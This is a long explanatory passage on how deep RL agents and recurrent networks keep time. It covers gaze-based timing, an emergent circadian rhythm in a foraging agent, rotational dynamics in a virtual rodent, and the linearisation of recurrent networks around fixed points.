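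This changes when the sequence restarts every T steps. Each unit then has a peak at 1/T, with strong harmonics if the unit fires only briefly. If the units also fire at evenly spaced times, PCA turns the sequence into pairs of waves. The two waves in the largest pair usually have a frequency of 1/T and are a quarter cycle apart, which is exactly what an oscillator would produce.

| Activity | One interval within a longer recording | Repeated without a pause |
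|---|---|---|
| Sine-wave oscillator, one cycle per interval | Broad peak just below 1/T | Single peak at 1/T |
| Counter that rises, then resets | Power falls with frequency | Peak at 1/T, harmonics falling as 1/k |
| Counter that rises for T steps and falls for T steps | Power falls to zero at 1/T | Peak at 1/(2T), nothing at 1/T |
| Unit that fires briefly in a sequence | Broad power at low frequencies | Peak at 1/T, many strong harmonics |

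### Keeping time with the eyes

Deverett and colleagues also trained an agent with a feedforward network in place of the LSTM. It learned more slowly and was less accurate, and it tended to make short intervals too long and long ones too short. But it did learn, which is surprising for a network that has no memory of the previous frame.

The agent used its gaze as a clock. After the Ready flash, it moved its gaze along much the same path in every trial. At the Set flash, it switched to a second path, which led to the target. When the sample interval was longer, its gaze had moved further along the first path and took longer to reach the target along the second. Deverett and colleagues call this "autostigmergy", after stigmergy, the biological term for animals coordinating by leaving traces in their surroundings. *Learning Policies with External Memory* had already applied stigmergy to reinforcement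 learning, with agents that alter what they will later perceive so that they can act well without internal memory.

PC1 of this agent's hidden units also differed between intervals, though less neatly than in the LSTM agent. If $p_t$ is the gaze position, $o(p_t)$ the resulting view and $a$ the movement that the agent chooses, then between flashes

$$
p_{t+1}=p_t+a\big(o(p_t)\big),\qquad h_t=F\big(o(p_t)\big).
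$$

The first equation has the same form as a recurrent network, except that the state it carries forward is the position of the gaze. The hidden units track time only because the view changes with time. If the gaze followed a loop that took T steps, the activity of every hidden unit that responded to position would repeat every T steps. The spectrum could then have a perfect peak at 1/T, even though the network has no memory that could hold a clock.

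### Recurrent agents can do this too

As with the cooking agents, an agent with an LSTM can still use its movements as a timer. If it walked back and forth on an eight-step route while it waited, its hidden state would have a rhythm of 0.125 cycles per step whether it kept time by its route, its memory or both.

Lin and colleagues found the two hard to separate when they let their agents move around a small arena during the delay. Some units still looked like ramping units and time cells. But when the researchers shuffled the time labels, the information in the hidden state did not fall significantly (p = 0.117), whereas shuffling the locations clearly reduced it. Much of the apparent timing came from where the agents were, though this doesn't rule out a separate time signal.

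Movement might also explain how an agent with an untrained LSTM learned to time intervals. Deverett and colleagues froze an LSTM at its random initial weights and trained only the rest of the agent, which learned the ready-set-go task as well as the ordinary LSTM agent. A random LSTM with its gates half open retains information about a flash for only about ten steps, far too short for an interval of 100 frames. The trained visual layers may have learned to send inputs that held the forget gates open, or the agent may have moved its gaze to keep its state changing. Deverett and colleagues did not publish this agent's gaze paths, so both explanations remain possible. Kabir and colleagues found that a frozen LSTM failed at a three-dimensional timing task, but their trained LSTM failed too, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result.

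A peer reviewer of *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* proposed a simple control in which the agent must keep its gaze inside a small box until the Set flash. The reviewer expected the feedforward agent to fail almost completely and the LSTM agent to be unaffected. The published paper doesn't include this experiment. Another reviewer pointed out that moving the fixation point would make the learned gaze path useless.

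A graded version could measure how much an agent relies on its surroundings. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) trained agents to find a goal on a grid, with or without a visible path to it. A simple agent with 16 weights per action did better with the path than one with 64 did without it. They use the difference in size as an upper bound on the memory that the environment replaces. For a timing agent, one could similarly train LSTMs of several sizes, with free movement and with a fixed gaze, and compare how many hidden units each condition needs.

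An analyst could move a trained agent a few steps ahead on its usual path without changing its hidden and cell states. If the agent then acted a few steps early, its position would be part of the clock. If it acted on time, the clock would more likely be in the LSTM, which the analyst could test directly by perturbing the hidden and cell states.

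## A foraging agent whose daily rhythm continued under constant light

Pednekar and colleagues compared their video agent to a circadian clock, although its training had no day-night cycle. In *Emergence of Adaptive Circadian Rhythms in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Labash, Stelzer and colleagues (2023) trained an agent under a light that went on and off on a fixed schedule, then held the light constant to see whether the agent's rhythm would continue.

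### Why the agent has to anticipate the night

The agent looks for food on a five-by-five grid. Food appears one item at a time at a random cell in a three-by-three area, and each item is worth 1 point. The agent's home is the bottom right cell, at least four steps from the food area. A day lasts 40 steps, 20 with the light on and 20 with it off. Food is just as plentiful in the dark, but the agent loses 2.5 points for every step it spends outside the home at night. It can eat at most one item per step, so it has a net loss of at least 1.5 points for each step it forages at night.

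The agent observes the light, its own position and orientation, and the position of the food. The light shows whether it is day but not how much of the day is left. An agent that stayed in the food area until dark would spend three or four steps outside on its way home and lose 7.5 to 10 points. To avoid this, it has to leave while the light is still on.

As Labash and colleagues point out, an agent could solve the task without an oscillator by counting the steps since the light came on. Their later tests matter because training would have rewarded either solution.

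The agent uses a Q-network, which estimates the total future reward after each possible action, with later rewards counting for less. The agent usually chooses the action with the highest estimate. After an LSTM with 128 units, the network splits into two branches. One estimates V, the value of the current situation, and the other estimates A(a), the advantage of each action a. The network combines them as

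$$
Q(a)=V+\Big[A(a)-\max_{a'}A(a')\Big].
$$

V is the same for every action, so it can't affect which one the agent chooses.

The agent trained for 37,500 episodes of four days each, or 6 million steps. Labash and colleagues then tested it in 1,000 runs of eight days each. It almost always got home on time or at most four steps late, even on the last four days, which went beyond the length of its training episodes. It left home at the first step of light during the first four days, but by day 8 it was leaving around the fourth step.

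The average LSTM activity also fell considerably during the fourth night, when a training episode would have ended. The LSTM therefore carried some information about which day it was, as well as the time of day.

Labash and colleagues refer only to "LSTM activation" and don't say whether they mean the hidden state or the cell state. The axis for their average runs from −15 to 10, but the hidden state can only range between −1 and 1, so the curve must show either the cell state or a sum over units.

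### The criteria for a circadian rhythm

Labash and colleagues take three criteria for a circadian rhythm from biology. The rhythm must be endogenous, so it continues with a period of about 24 hours when no light or temperature signal indicates the time of day. It must be entrainable, so an outside signal can shift it, as daylight does after a long flight. It must also be temperature-compensated, so its period stays roughly the same in warm and cold conditions, although heat speeds up most biological processes.

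They tested the first two. Their simulated world has no temperature, so the third doesn't apply.

### Holding the light constant

To test whether the rhythm was endogenous, Labash and colleagues gave the trained agent four normal days to synchronise its rhythm with the light, then kept the light either on or off from step 160 to step 320. The average LSTM activity over 1,000 runs changed shape but kept a period of about 40 steps, and the agent's behaviour also remained rhythmic.

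The light can't have driven this rhythm, because a constant signal has no power at any frequency above zero. A simple counter that starts when the light comes on doesn't explain the rhythm either, because it would send the agent home once and then not restart without another dawn.

The change of shape is harder to interpret because the light became constant after day 4, which is also when training episodes ended. Some of the change could come from running the network for longer than in training. The eight-day runs with normal light are the right comparison, since they also went beyond day 4.

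Four cycles are also too few to prove that the rhythm would last indefinitely. An oscillation that lost 10% of its strength each day would still have 66% of it after four days. Averaging over runs makes fading harder to judge, because the average also shrinks if individual runs drift out of phase. If equally strong sine waves with a 40-step period varied in timing with a standard deviation of ten steps, their average would be only 29% as high as each wave. Continuing single runs for several thousand steps would show whether the rhythm fades.

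The recording is long enough to give only a rough period. In a spectrum of 160 steps, one cycle per 40-step day falls on bin 4, and the neighbouring bins correspond to periods of 53 and 32 steps. The agent's departures from the food area give a more precise estimate, since a clock with a 41-step period would be four steps late after four cycles.

### Whether movement could carry the rhythm

Under constant light, the agent still sees its position change as it walks around. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, a network without memory used its own movements as a timer. The foraging agent could combine movement and memory. Leaving home might start one count and arriving home another, so that each journey triggers the next. This loop would continue in constant light even if the LSTM couldn't produce a rhythm by itself.

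Movement alone is unlikely to explain the rhythm. The food appears at random places, so the agent takes a different route in every run, yet the rhythm still appears when the runs are averaged. If the agent also goes home at its usual time and stands still there, its observation doesn't change until it leaves. It could then track how long it has waited only through the LSTM's state.

A more direct test would hold the position, orientation and food inputs constant, along with the light, while the LSTM ran. If the 40-step rhythm continued, it would be endogenous to the network, and if it stopped, it would depend on the feedback loop between the agent and its surroundings. The video agent's test on constant frames came closer, because its actions couldn't change what it saw, but that test lasted only 20 steps.

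### Watching the peak appear during training

To see when the rhythm emerged, Labash and colleagues tested the network under constant light after each of the early training episodes. They took the power spectrum of one LSTM unit each time and placed the spectra side by side. The result is a spectrogram, with training episodes along one axis, frequency along the other and colour for power. (Spectrograms usually show how a spectrum changes during a single recording. This one shows how it changes as the network learns.)

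The single unit's spectrum had no clear peak at first, but after 60 to 80 episodes one appeared near one cycle per day, or 0.025 cycles per step. The average spectrum of all 128 units looked much the same, so the result didn't depend on a lucky choice of unit. Labash and colleagues applied the Fourier transform directly to the units' activity, so the peak isn't an artifact of the waves that principal component analysis can create.

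The early columns serve as a null model, because the same architecture in the same constant light produced no clear peak before it had learned much. Each column comes from a single test run, but a chance fluctuation would be unlikely to persist across many columns, as the peak does.

Labash and colleagues also plotted the logarithm of the power, which makes weak peaks visible. A peak with 1% of the main peak's power would almost vanish on an ordinary colour scale, but on a logarithmic scale it is only two powers of ten lower. The logarithmic plot showed further peaks at multiples of the daily frequency. Griffiths, Duecker and colleagues (2026), in *Rhythmic stimulation elicits multiple, concurrent neural responses*, note that one can't tell harmonics from separate rhythms using a Fourier spectrum, but a single daily rhythm that isn't a sine wave would be enough to produce these peaks.

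Over the 37,500 episodes, the peak remained under constant day but disappeared and returned several times under constant night, so whether the agent passes the constant-night test depends on when training stops. Labash and colleagues suggest that the agent needs to keep time only during the day, because at night it can wait at home until the light comes on. A recurrent network with its light input fixed at 1 is a different system from the same network with the input fixed at 0, so one can keep cycling while the other settles into a steady state.

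### A rhythm that came before the skill

The peak appeared surprisingly early in training, roughly a hundred times sooner than good performance. Labash and colleagues trained seven models to measure progress, and the average reward was still not positive after about 5,000 episodes and was highest at about 8,000. The agent therefore can't have acquired the rhythm by first learning to get home on time.

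The need to predict reward could explain this. Take an agent that always stays outside and finds no food. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Labash and colleagues used, and ignoring the end of the episode, its expected future loss at nightfall is

$$
\frac{2.5}{(1-0.99)(1+0.99^{20})}\approx 138
$$

points. At dawn it is about 112, because the next penalties are 20 steps away. An accurate estimate of V has to rise and fall by about 25 points every day, even if the agent has no idea how to avoid the loss. The network would thus benefit from tracking the time of day long before it could use that information to choose actions. Lin and colleagues found something similar in agents whose ramping units probably reflected expected reward.

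The agent also kept leaving the food area rhythmically in constant light, which shows that the rhythm affected its actions by the end of training. A rhythm that affected only V would not have changed the agent's choice of action.

### The claimed bifurcation

A bifurcation is a sudden change in the kind of behaviour a system produces when one of its parameters changes slightly. Labash and colleagues argue that training caused a bifurcation in the LSTM, from activity that settled to activity that kept cycling.

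They plotted one unit's activity against its own activity ten steps, or a quarter of a day, earlier. In this plot, a constant value gives a single point, and a sine wave with a 40-step period gives a circle, since a quarter-cycle delay turns a cosine into a sine. The unit's activity stayed near zero for the first episodes. Small loops appeared after about 55 episodes and grew until about episode 100. The activity had a period of about 40 steps from the time the loops appeared.

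The simplest model of this pattern has an amplitude r and a phase θ:

$$
r_{t+1}=r_t\,(1+\mu-r_t^2),\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\frac{2\pi}{40}.
$$

If μ is slightly below zero, any oscillation fades. If it is slightly above zero, the amplitude settles at √μ, so it starts tiny and grows with μ. The period is 40 on both sides of the change. In other bifurcations, a cycle can appear at full size or start with an extremely long period that gradually shortens.

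Labash and colleagues therefore conjecture a supercritical Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, in which a stable cycle grows from a fixed point in a system with discrete time steps. Their curves fit this conjecture, but computing the eigenvalues of the network's equations would test it more directly.

The exact moment of the bifurcation is also hard to find from activity. With μ = −0.01, an oscillation still has 67% of its strength after a day, so a network just before the bifurcation can look rhythmic for a while. In constant day, the daily peak appeared earlier in the logarithmic spectrogram than in the ordinary one. Those first faint peaks could come from a very small lasting cycle or from a fading one.

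### Shifting the day

To test entrainability, Labash and colleagues changed the light schedule without retraining the agent.

| Change to the schedule | Result |
|---|---|
| Second day's light lasts 10 steps longer | Agent leaves the food area too early on day 3, then adjusts and is back in step by day 6 |
| Second night lasts 10 steps longer | Same, with a slightly stronger effect on day 3 |
| Day and night swap places | Agent adapts after four cycles |
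| 23 steps of light, 23 of darkness | LSTM rhythm slows to match, but the agent leaves too early |
| 17 steps of light, 23 of darkness | Agent leaves at a nearly optimal time |
| 23 steps of light, 17 of darkness | Agent leaves at a nearly optimal time |

The temporary error on day 3 is strong evidence against a counter that restarts from zero at every dawn, because such a counter would have been correct again as soon as the light came on. The agent instead behaved like a traveller with jet lag, whose internal clock is still partly on the old schedule.

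With a 17-step day, a counter set for 20 steps would get the agent home about three steps late every time, however many days it had to adjust. The agent learned nothing new during these tests, so its existing dynamics must have used the changed timing of the light to correct its departure time.

### One step of light at the wrong time

The next experiment measured how the light corrects the rhythm. After four normal days, Labash and colleagues held the light constant, then reversed it for one step at some point on day 5. On day 6 they measured how far the rhythm had shifted. A plot of this shift against the time of the reversal is called a phase response curve. They measured one for each of the 128 units, averaged over 200 runs, in two separately trained models.

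All the shifts were small, between about three steps backward and two steps forward. In one model, a step of light moved the clock forward near dawn and back near dusk, much as morning and evening light shift the human body clock. A step of darkness had the opposite effects. In the other model, the largest shifts came from missing light around dawn, which suggests that it set its clock mainly in the morning.

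These curves explain how the clock can stay in step with the day. Suppose for simplicity that one light pulse arrives every $T_e$ steps and the clock's own period is $T_0$. Let $\varphi_n$ be the time on the internal clock when pulse n arrives, and $\Delta(\varphi)$ the shift that the pulse causes, with positive values moving the clock forward. Then

$$
\varphi_{n+1}=\varphi_n+\Delta(\varphi_n)+T_e-T_0.
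$$

When both periods are 40 steps, the clock stays in step if the pulse arrives at a phase where Δ is zero. A small timing error near that phase is multiplied by 1 + Δ′ each day, where Δ′ is the slope of the curve, so the error shrinks if the slope is between −2 and 0. With a slope in that range, the pulse slows a clock that is ahead.

The same equation explains the 46-step day. The clock has to lose six steps in every cycle, so it can stay synchronized with the light only where Δ = −6. It can get this delay by running ahead of the light, so that its internal evening falls in the last part of the real day, when light moves the clock back. But running ahead also makes an agent leave the food area too early, as this one did.

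The small shifts are enough to explain the recovery from jet lag. A clock that is wrong by m steps receives the wrong light for 2m steps a day, m around dawn and m around dusk. If each of those steps moved the clock a quarter of a step in the right direction, and the effects added up, the error would halve every day. An error of ten steps would fall to 1.25 in three days.

A counter that restarted at dawn would probably have treated a flash in constant darkness as a new dawn, with shifts of up to 20 steps. The measured curves don't show this pattern. But they are weaker evidence than changing the hidden state directly, because the LSTM's gates can make the same input have different effects at different times, even in a counter.

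### Other networks and other seeds

Labash and colleagues repeated the constant-light and jet-lag tests with different optimizers, initial weights, layer sizes and types of recurrent unit. Most variants developed a rhythm of about one day and adjusted within two or three days of a shift. One variant with a strong penalty on large weights didn't adjust properly.

The exception in the constant-light test was a simple recurrent network without gates, which kept oscillating but faster than once per day. It still adjusted to the jet-lag schedule. An endogenous rhythm therefore doesn't have to match the period of the task. The network may need the light to keep daily time, or the faster rhythm may have another role.

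### Oscillators and evoked responses in the brain

Neuroscientists have a similar dispute about how the brain responds to rhythmic sounds and images. If a speaker produces four syllables per second, the spectrum of a listener's brain activity usually has a peak at 4 Hz. In *The Involvement of Endogenous Neural Oscillations in the Processing of Rhythmic Input* (2018), Zoefel, ten Oever and Sack describe two explanations. The brain may contain an oscillator that aligns with the syllables, or each syllable may evoke a separate response, and four responses per second look like a 4 Hz rhythm. Harmonics don't settle the question, because both kinds of activity can be non-sinusoidal.

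In speech research, the closest equivalent of the constant-light test is to stop the sound and see whether the neural rhythm continues. Van Bree, Sohoglu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Sustained neural rhythms reveal endogenous oscillations supporting speech perception* and interpreted the continuing rhythms as true oscillations. But Zoefel and colleagues warn that such aftereffects mostly last less than a second and could be the brief ringing of a filter, like that of a struck bell. An agent's rhythm can fade in the same way, but the analyst can run a simulation for as many cycles as they want.

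Another test changes the rate of the stimulus. If every sound evokes a response 100 milliseconds later, the delay is a sixth of a cycle when sounds come every 600 milliseconds, but two thirds of a cycle when they come every 150 milliseconds. An oscillator that adapts to each rate should respond at a more constant point in the cycle.

Damsma, de Roo and colleagues (2025), in *Tempo-dependent selective enhancement of neural responses at the beat frequency*, played a rhythm at five speeds to 12 people. Both an oscillator model and an evoked-response model reproduced the peaks near the beat rate that people tend to prefer, about 2 Hz. On a scale where 1 means the phase is the same at every speed, the oscillator model scored 0.80, the evoked-response model 0.23 and the brain recordings 0.41. The brain responses could therefore reflect a mixture of both mechanisms. The foraging agent's early departures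 on 46-step days show that even a real oscillator can change phase when the outside rhythm differs from its own.

In *Phase Alignment of Low-Frequency Neural Activity to the Amplitude Envelope of Speech*, Oganian, Kojima and colleagues (2023) slowed speech to a third of its normal rate and found stronger evidence for evoked responses. Both models fitted the pattern in the brain recordings at normal speed, but only the evoked-response model fitted it when speech was slowed.

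According to *Brain oscillations*, an oscillator should also align only with rhythms near its own frequency, whereas a passive system can follow any rhythm. Zoefel and colleagues add that a stronger stimulus should widen the range of frequencies an oscillator can align with. An analyst could test the agent for both effects by varying the day length and reducing the contrast between light and dark. Labash and colleagues tested only one other day length, at full contrast.

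A simpler control is to analyse the stimulus itself. In *Do Not Forget the Stimulus*, López-Madrona, Pesnot Lerousseau and Morillon (2026) re-examined a study that had treated brain activity as a sign of an oscillator because it lasted more than one cycle after sharp rises in loudness. They ran the study's analysis on the speech recording instead of the brain activity and found a closely matching pattern. For the foraging agent, the same control would mean computing the spectrum of everything it observes, including its own position, which may still repeat every 40 steps under constant light.

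## A virtual rodent whose rhythms follow its body

The foraging agent's body was only a position on a grid. An agent with legs also senses every swing of its joints, so walking sends a rhythmic signal into its network. Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues trained a simulated rat with such a body in *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent* (2019 preprint), and one of the rat's tasks required it to time an interval.

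### Two taps, 800 milliseconds apart

The rodent has 38 controllable degrees of freedom and proportions based on measurements of laboratory rats. It sees through a camera on its head and senses its joint angles, joint velocities, acceleration and paw contact with the ground. A single network learned four tasks: running along a corridor with gaps, collecting orbs in a maze, climbing out of a hilly bowl, and tapping an orb twice. In the tapping task, the rodent has to touch the orb with a forepaw, then touch it again 800 ms later, give or take 100 ms. Both touches earn a reward, but a badly timed second touch leads to a time-out.

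The network has a core and a policy, both made of LSTMs. The core learns to predict reward and sends its output to the policy, which chooses the movements. The policy has one to three layers and also receives sensory input directly from the body. Training the policy doesn't change the core, so anything the core represents about time is there because it helped to predict reward. Learning to predict reward probably also produced the ramps that Lin and colleagues found in their agents.

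An interval of 800 ms corresponds to a target frequency of 1.25 Hz. The tolerance makes any frequency from 1.11 to 1.43 Hz acceptable.

### Fitting a rotation

Merel and colleagues searched for rhythms with jPCA, a method that Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, developed for recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys. It starts with ordinary PCA and keeps the first six components. If x(t) is the list of their six values at time t, the next step is to find the matrix M that best predicts how x changes:

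$$
\dot x(t)=M\,x(t),\qquad M^{\top}=-M .
$$

A linear system can usually grow, shrink or rotate. The second condition, called skew-symmetry, leaves only rotation. Transposing the single number $x^{\top}Mx$ reverses its sign, so it must be zero, and the distance of x from the origin can't change:

$$
\frac{d}{dt}\lVert x\rVert^2=2\,x^{\top}Mx=0 .
$$

The eigenvalues of M come in three pairs, $\pm i\omega_1$, $\pm i\omega_2$ and $\pm i\omega_3$. Each pair corresponds to a plane in which the state rotates at a frequency of $\omega_j/2\pi$, and the analyst ranks the planes from fastest to slowest. Comparing the fit with that of an unrestricted M shows how much of the predictable change is rotation.

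A characteristic frequency means something different from a Fourier peak. With only two components, x and y, the best fit is

$$
\omega=\frac{\sum (x\dot y-y\dot x)}{\sum (x^2+y^2)},
$$

which is an average turning speed. Nothing has to repeat. Suppose that the state starts from a different point on a circle in each kind of trial and covers a quarter of the circle in 200 ms. jPCA would give a frequency of 1.25 Hz although the state never completes a cycle. Churchland and colleagues themselves plotted only 200 ms of activity, in which their fastest rotations, at about 2.5 Hz, complete half a turn.

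jPCA can find a rotation only if the activity contains two patterns about a quarter of a cycle apart, whereas a power spectrum can show a rhythm without them. If all the units rose and fell exactly in step five times a second, the spectrum would have a sharp peak at 5 Hz, but there would be no rotation.

jPCA also returns the best rotations it can find in any data, so finding a plane means little without a measure of how well it fits. And it can't find a rotation outside the first six components. *Rotational component analysis* is a newer alternative that can pick out a plane with little variance. In *Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior* (2026), it recovered a consistent rotation from single trials of a reaching monkey (with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.89), where jPCA found almost none (0.05). But greater sensitivity doesn't help explain where a rotation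 comes from.

### Slow rotations in the core, fast ones in the policy

The rodent's core rotated more slowly than its policy in all the tasks. During the tapping task, the core's fastest plane turned as the rodent approached a reward, and its second fastest turned as the rodent switched between running to the orb and tapping it. In the policy, the fastest plane followed the phase of the running stride, and the second fastest followed the phase of the two-tap sequence. The policy also had planes that followed running in the maze, where the rodent had no interval to time.

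The plane that followed the two-tap sequence is the natural candidate for a clock. Merel and colleagues plot the planes' frequencies but don't state them in the text, so it is unclear whether this one turns at about 1.25 Hz. That frequency would be weak evidence of a clock, because any movement that fills the time between the taps and then returns to its starting point has roughly the same frequency. A different frequency wouldn't rule out a clock, since a plane that made half a turn between the taps, at 0.63 Hz, could time the interval equally well.

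Merel and colleagues also computed ordinary power spectra, averaged over the first ten principal components and weighted by variance. The peaks they marked correspond to locomotion. The rodent galloped at 4 to 5 strides per second, as real rats do. The tapping interval would be much harder to see, because the rodent taps only twice before running to another orb. A single cycle of a 1.25 Hz wave spreads its power over a band about 1.1 Hz wide, while a long run of regular strides produces a narrow peak. So gait would stand out in the spectrum even if the rodent had a perfect clock.

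Between the taps, units in both the core and the policy peaked one after another, evenly covering the interval. A sequence like this can serve as a time code, as in the agents with a built-in sequence. But policy units also fired in sequence during running, jumping and spinning, when they could simply have been following the legs' movement.

Between the taps, the activity also varied less from trial to trial than it did before or after them. The units' only noise comes from the body, whose movements are partly random, and reaches them through the senses. The drop in variability therefore suggests that the rodent moved more consistently between the taps.

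### The dispute over rotations

Sequential firing is enough for jPCA to find rotations. Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation*, simulated 218 neurons that each fired a single burst, slightly later than the neuron before. The strength of each burst was random, and the simulation had no other features of motor cortex. jPCA still found rotations, which disappeared when all the neurons fired at once.

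The standard version of jPCA first subtracts the average over all conditions (here, the different kinds of reach), which removes most of a sequence that is the same in all of them. The circles appeared only when Lebedev and colleagues skipped this step or started the sequence at different times in different conditions. They consider the subtraction arbitrary, but Churchland and colleagues had included it so that a response common to all reaches wouldn't be mistaken for a rotation.

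Lebedev and colleagues then used ordinary linear regression to map the monkey recordings onto a circle. The same technique produced a figure of eight, which also appeared in reaches they had left out of the fit. Nobody would take the figure of eight for a brain mechanism, so they think the circle needs more support too.

This criticism applies to the rodent. Merel and colleagues describe its rotations as "likely a signature of" the sequences they had already found, so the two findings shouldn't count as separate evidence. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* likewise treats the rotations in another trained recurrent network as a by-product of units firing in order.

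Defenders of the method have mainly tried to show that the rotations are stronger than simpler properties of the data would produce. Churchland and colleagues shuffled their recordings and the rotations disappeared. Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, found that this shuffle was too weak to expose trivial rotations and proposed a stricter one. A later test compares the recordings with artificial data that have the same covariances across neurons, times and conditions. Smoothness can produce waves on its own, but it isn't a sufficient explanation if the real data rotate more than the artificial data.

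Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev later examined 59 recordings in *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (2024). They found a sequence in all the datasets, including some in which earlier studies had reported no rotation. They conclude that a sequence is enough to make the activity in one condition rotate, but not enough to make all conditions rotate together. This partly supports the defenders, since Churchland and colleagues' main finding was rotation in a common direction. It still doesn't show whether the network generates the pattern or receives it.

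### Rotations that arrive through the senses

A swinging joint produces a rotation by itself. If its angle follows a cosine, its velocity follows a sine:

$$
\theta(t)=\cos\omega t,\qquad \dot\theta(t)=-\omega\sin\omega t .
$$

The rodent's network receives both joint angles and joint velocities, which are a quarter of a cycle apart, and jPCA detects this phase difference. The rodent's gait can therefore produce a spectral peak and a plane of rotation in the policy even if the LSTMs contribute no rhythm of their own.

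Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021), in *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, tested how far this explanation goes. They trained networks to return a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles to its position after a push, using sensory feedback delayed by 50 ms. Activity in the output layer rotated at 2.0 and 0.7 Hz in its two leading planes, while the joint angles and velocities rotated at 1.1 Hz. A linear combination of all the sensory signals, including muscle activity, reproduced the output layer's rotations almost perfectly (R² = 0.99).

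That last number could be misleading, because the network's output moves the arm and so helps create the signals that predict it. Kalidindi and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by removing all recurrent connections before training. The network still learned the task, and its activity still rotated, at 1.0 and 0.74 Hz. Without recurrent connections, the network has no memory and can't contain a clock, yet its rotations fitted significantly better than those in artificial data with matching covariances (p = 0.02). A rotation can therefore pass the strict test even when it comes entirely from the body.

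The rotations also depended on how the arm moved. When the networks had to follow a target at constant speed, so that the arm never stopped or turned back, the R² of the fit for the recurrent network fell to 0.13, from 0.55 in the pushing task.

Animals provide examples of both sources. Churchland and colleagues found rotations in a leech's nervous system as it produced the swimming rhythm. The nervous system had been isolated from the body, so body movements couldn't have caused the rotations. They also found a rhythm of about 1 Hz in the motor cortex of a walking monkey, whose arm moved at about the same rate. The cortex may have driven the arm, but sensations from the arm could also have driven the cortex.

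The rodent is in the same position as the monkey, but an analyst could put it in the leech's position by freezing all its sensory inputs mid-stride while the LSTMs keep running. As with the foraging agent, if the rhythm continued, the network would be generating it. A rhythm that stopped would be weaker evidence against an internal oscillator here, because frozen inputs are so unusual mid-stride that they might disrupt a real one. Freezing the inputs just after the first tap would test the slower plane in the same way.

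### Silencing units and replaying their activity

Merel and colleagues did intervene in the network during the tapping task. Each of two separately trained agents had a characteristic movement for reaching the orb. One reared up, and the other made a spinning jump. The researchers ranked units by how strongly their activity changed during the movement, then clamped the top units to their mean values between the first and second taps. A clamped unit can't carry information about time, but it still sends its average signal to the other units.

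Clamping 64 of the 128 units in the final policy layer disrupted the spinning jump. Clamping core units had less effect, and the rodent still jumped but sometimes missed the orb. Silencing the core also reduced task success less than silencing the policy did.

They also did the reverse, overwriting the cell state with the average activity recorded during a particular behaviour. Replaying the activity of a spin in the policy sometimes made the rodent spin during the tapping task, depending on its posture and what it was already doing. This worked more reliably in layers closer to the motor output. Replaying it in the core rarely caused a spin but occasionally produced dashes like those the rodent made when searching the maze.

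These experiments are good evidence that policy activity controls movement and that the core has more to do with where the movement is directed. None of them targeted timing, since the researchers chose units for their role in a rear or a jump. A trial also fails whether the rodent taps at the wrong moment or misses the orb altogether, so a lower success rate can't show that an internal clock has stopped.

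The spinning jump might even serve as the clock. If the rodent always jumps after the first tap and lands by the orb about 800 ms later, it doesn't need to measure the interval separately, much like the agent that timed intervals by moving its gaze.

### Moving the second tap

A test of timing would shift the phase of the suspected component and measure when the second tap comes. Let the two columns of V span the policy plane that follows the two-tap sequence, let $\bar c$ be the average cell state, and let $R_\varphi$ be a rotation by the angle φ in the direction in which the plane normally turns. Shortly after the first tap, the analyst changes the cell state once:

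$$
c_t \;\to\; c_t+V\,(R_\varphi-I)\,V^{\top}(c_t-\bar c),\qquad \varphi=2\pi f\delta .
$$

This moves the component ahead by δ seconds and leaves every other direction of the cell state unchanged. Here, f is the plane's frequency. If the analyst made the change before the network computed its hidden state, both the cell state and the hidden state would carry the shift. At 1.25 Hz, a shift of 50 ms is an angle of 22.5 degrees. If the path isn't close to a circle, the analyst could instead give the component the average values it has 50 ms later.

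If the plane is part of the clock, the second tap should come about 50 ms early, and a backward shift should delay it by the same amount. If tap times had a standard deviation of 40 ms, the average difference between 100 shifted and 100 normal trials would have a standard error of about 6 ms, so the effect would be easy to measure. Making equally large changes in the running plane and in randomly chosen planes would show whether any disturbance of that size moves the tap.

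If the tap didn't move, the analyst would need to check how long the shift lasted. The body would still be in its old position, so sensory input might undo the shift within a few steps. That would suggest that the component follows the body rather than timing the interval. The analyst could test this directly by feeding the network sensory signals from 50 ms later in a normal trial, without editing its cell state.

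If the tap did move, the shift might only have made the rodent complete its jump faster. Slightly stronger gravity in the simulation could test whether the rodent has a separate clock, because it would land sooner. A rodent with a separate clock could wait on the ground until 800 ms had passed, while one that used the jump as its timer would tap early.

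## Small recurrent networks whose frequencies are computed from their equations

A power spectrum describes a network's activity in one recording. An analyst with the network's weights can also calculate whether it would oscillate if its input were held constant, and if so, how fast and for how long. Unlike a spectrum, this calculation can show whether the network is able to sustain a rhythm by itself. Neuroscientists often do it for small networks that they train on timing tasks.

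### From a fixed point to a frequency

Write one step of a recurrent network as

$$
h_{t+1}=F(h_t,x).
$$

If the input $x$ stays the same, each hidden state determines the next one. A fixed point is a state $h^*$ that does not change, so $F(h^*,x)=h^*$. Fixed points depend on the input (*The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, 2020), so a network can have different ones in the light and in the dark. Analysts usually find them numerically, by starting from states that the network visits and adjusting them until $\lVert F(h,x)-h\rVert^2$ is almost zero.

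The next step is to work out what happens after a small push away from the fixed point. If δ is the displacement, then

$$
\delta_{t+1}\approx J\,\delta_t,\qquad J_{ij}=\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial h_j}.
$$

The Jacobian matrix J records how much each unit's next value changes when another unit's current value changes slightly. Linearisation replaces the full equations with this matrix.

The eigenvalues of J give the frequency and the rate of decay. A complex eigenvalue has a modulus r and an angle θ, and it always has a partner at the angle −θ. Together they make the displacement follow

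$$
r^{t}\cos(\theta t+\varphi),
$$

where φ depends on the push. This oscillates at θ/2π cycles per step. If r is below 1, it halves every ln 2/(−ln r) steps.

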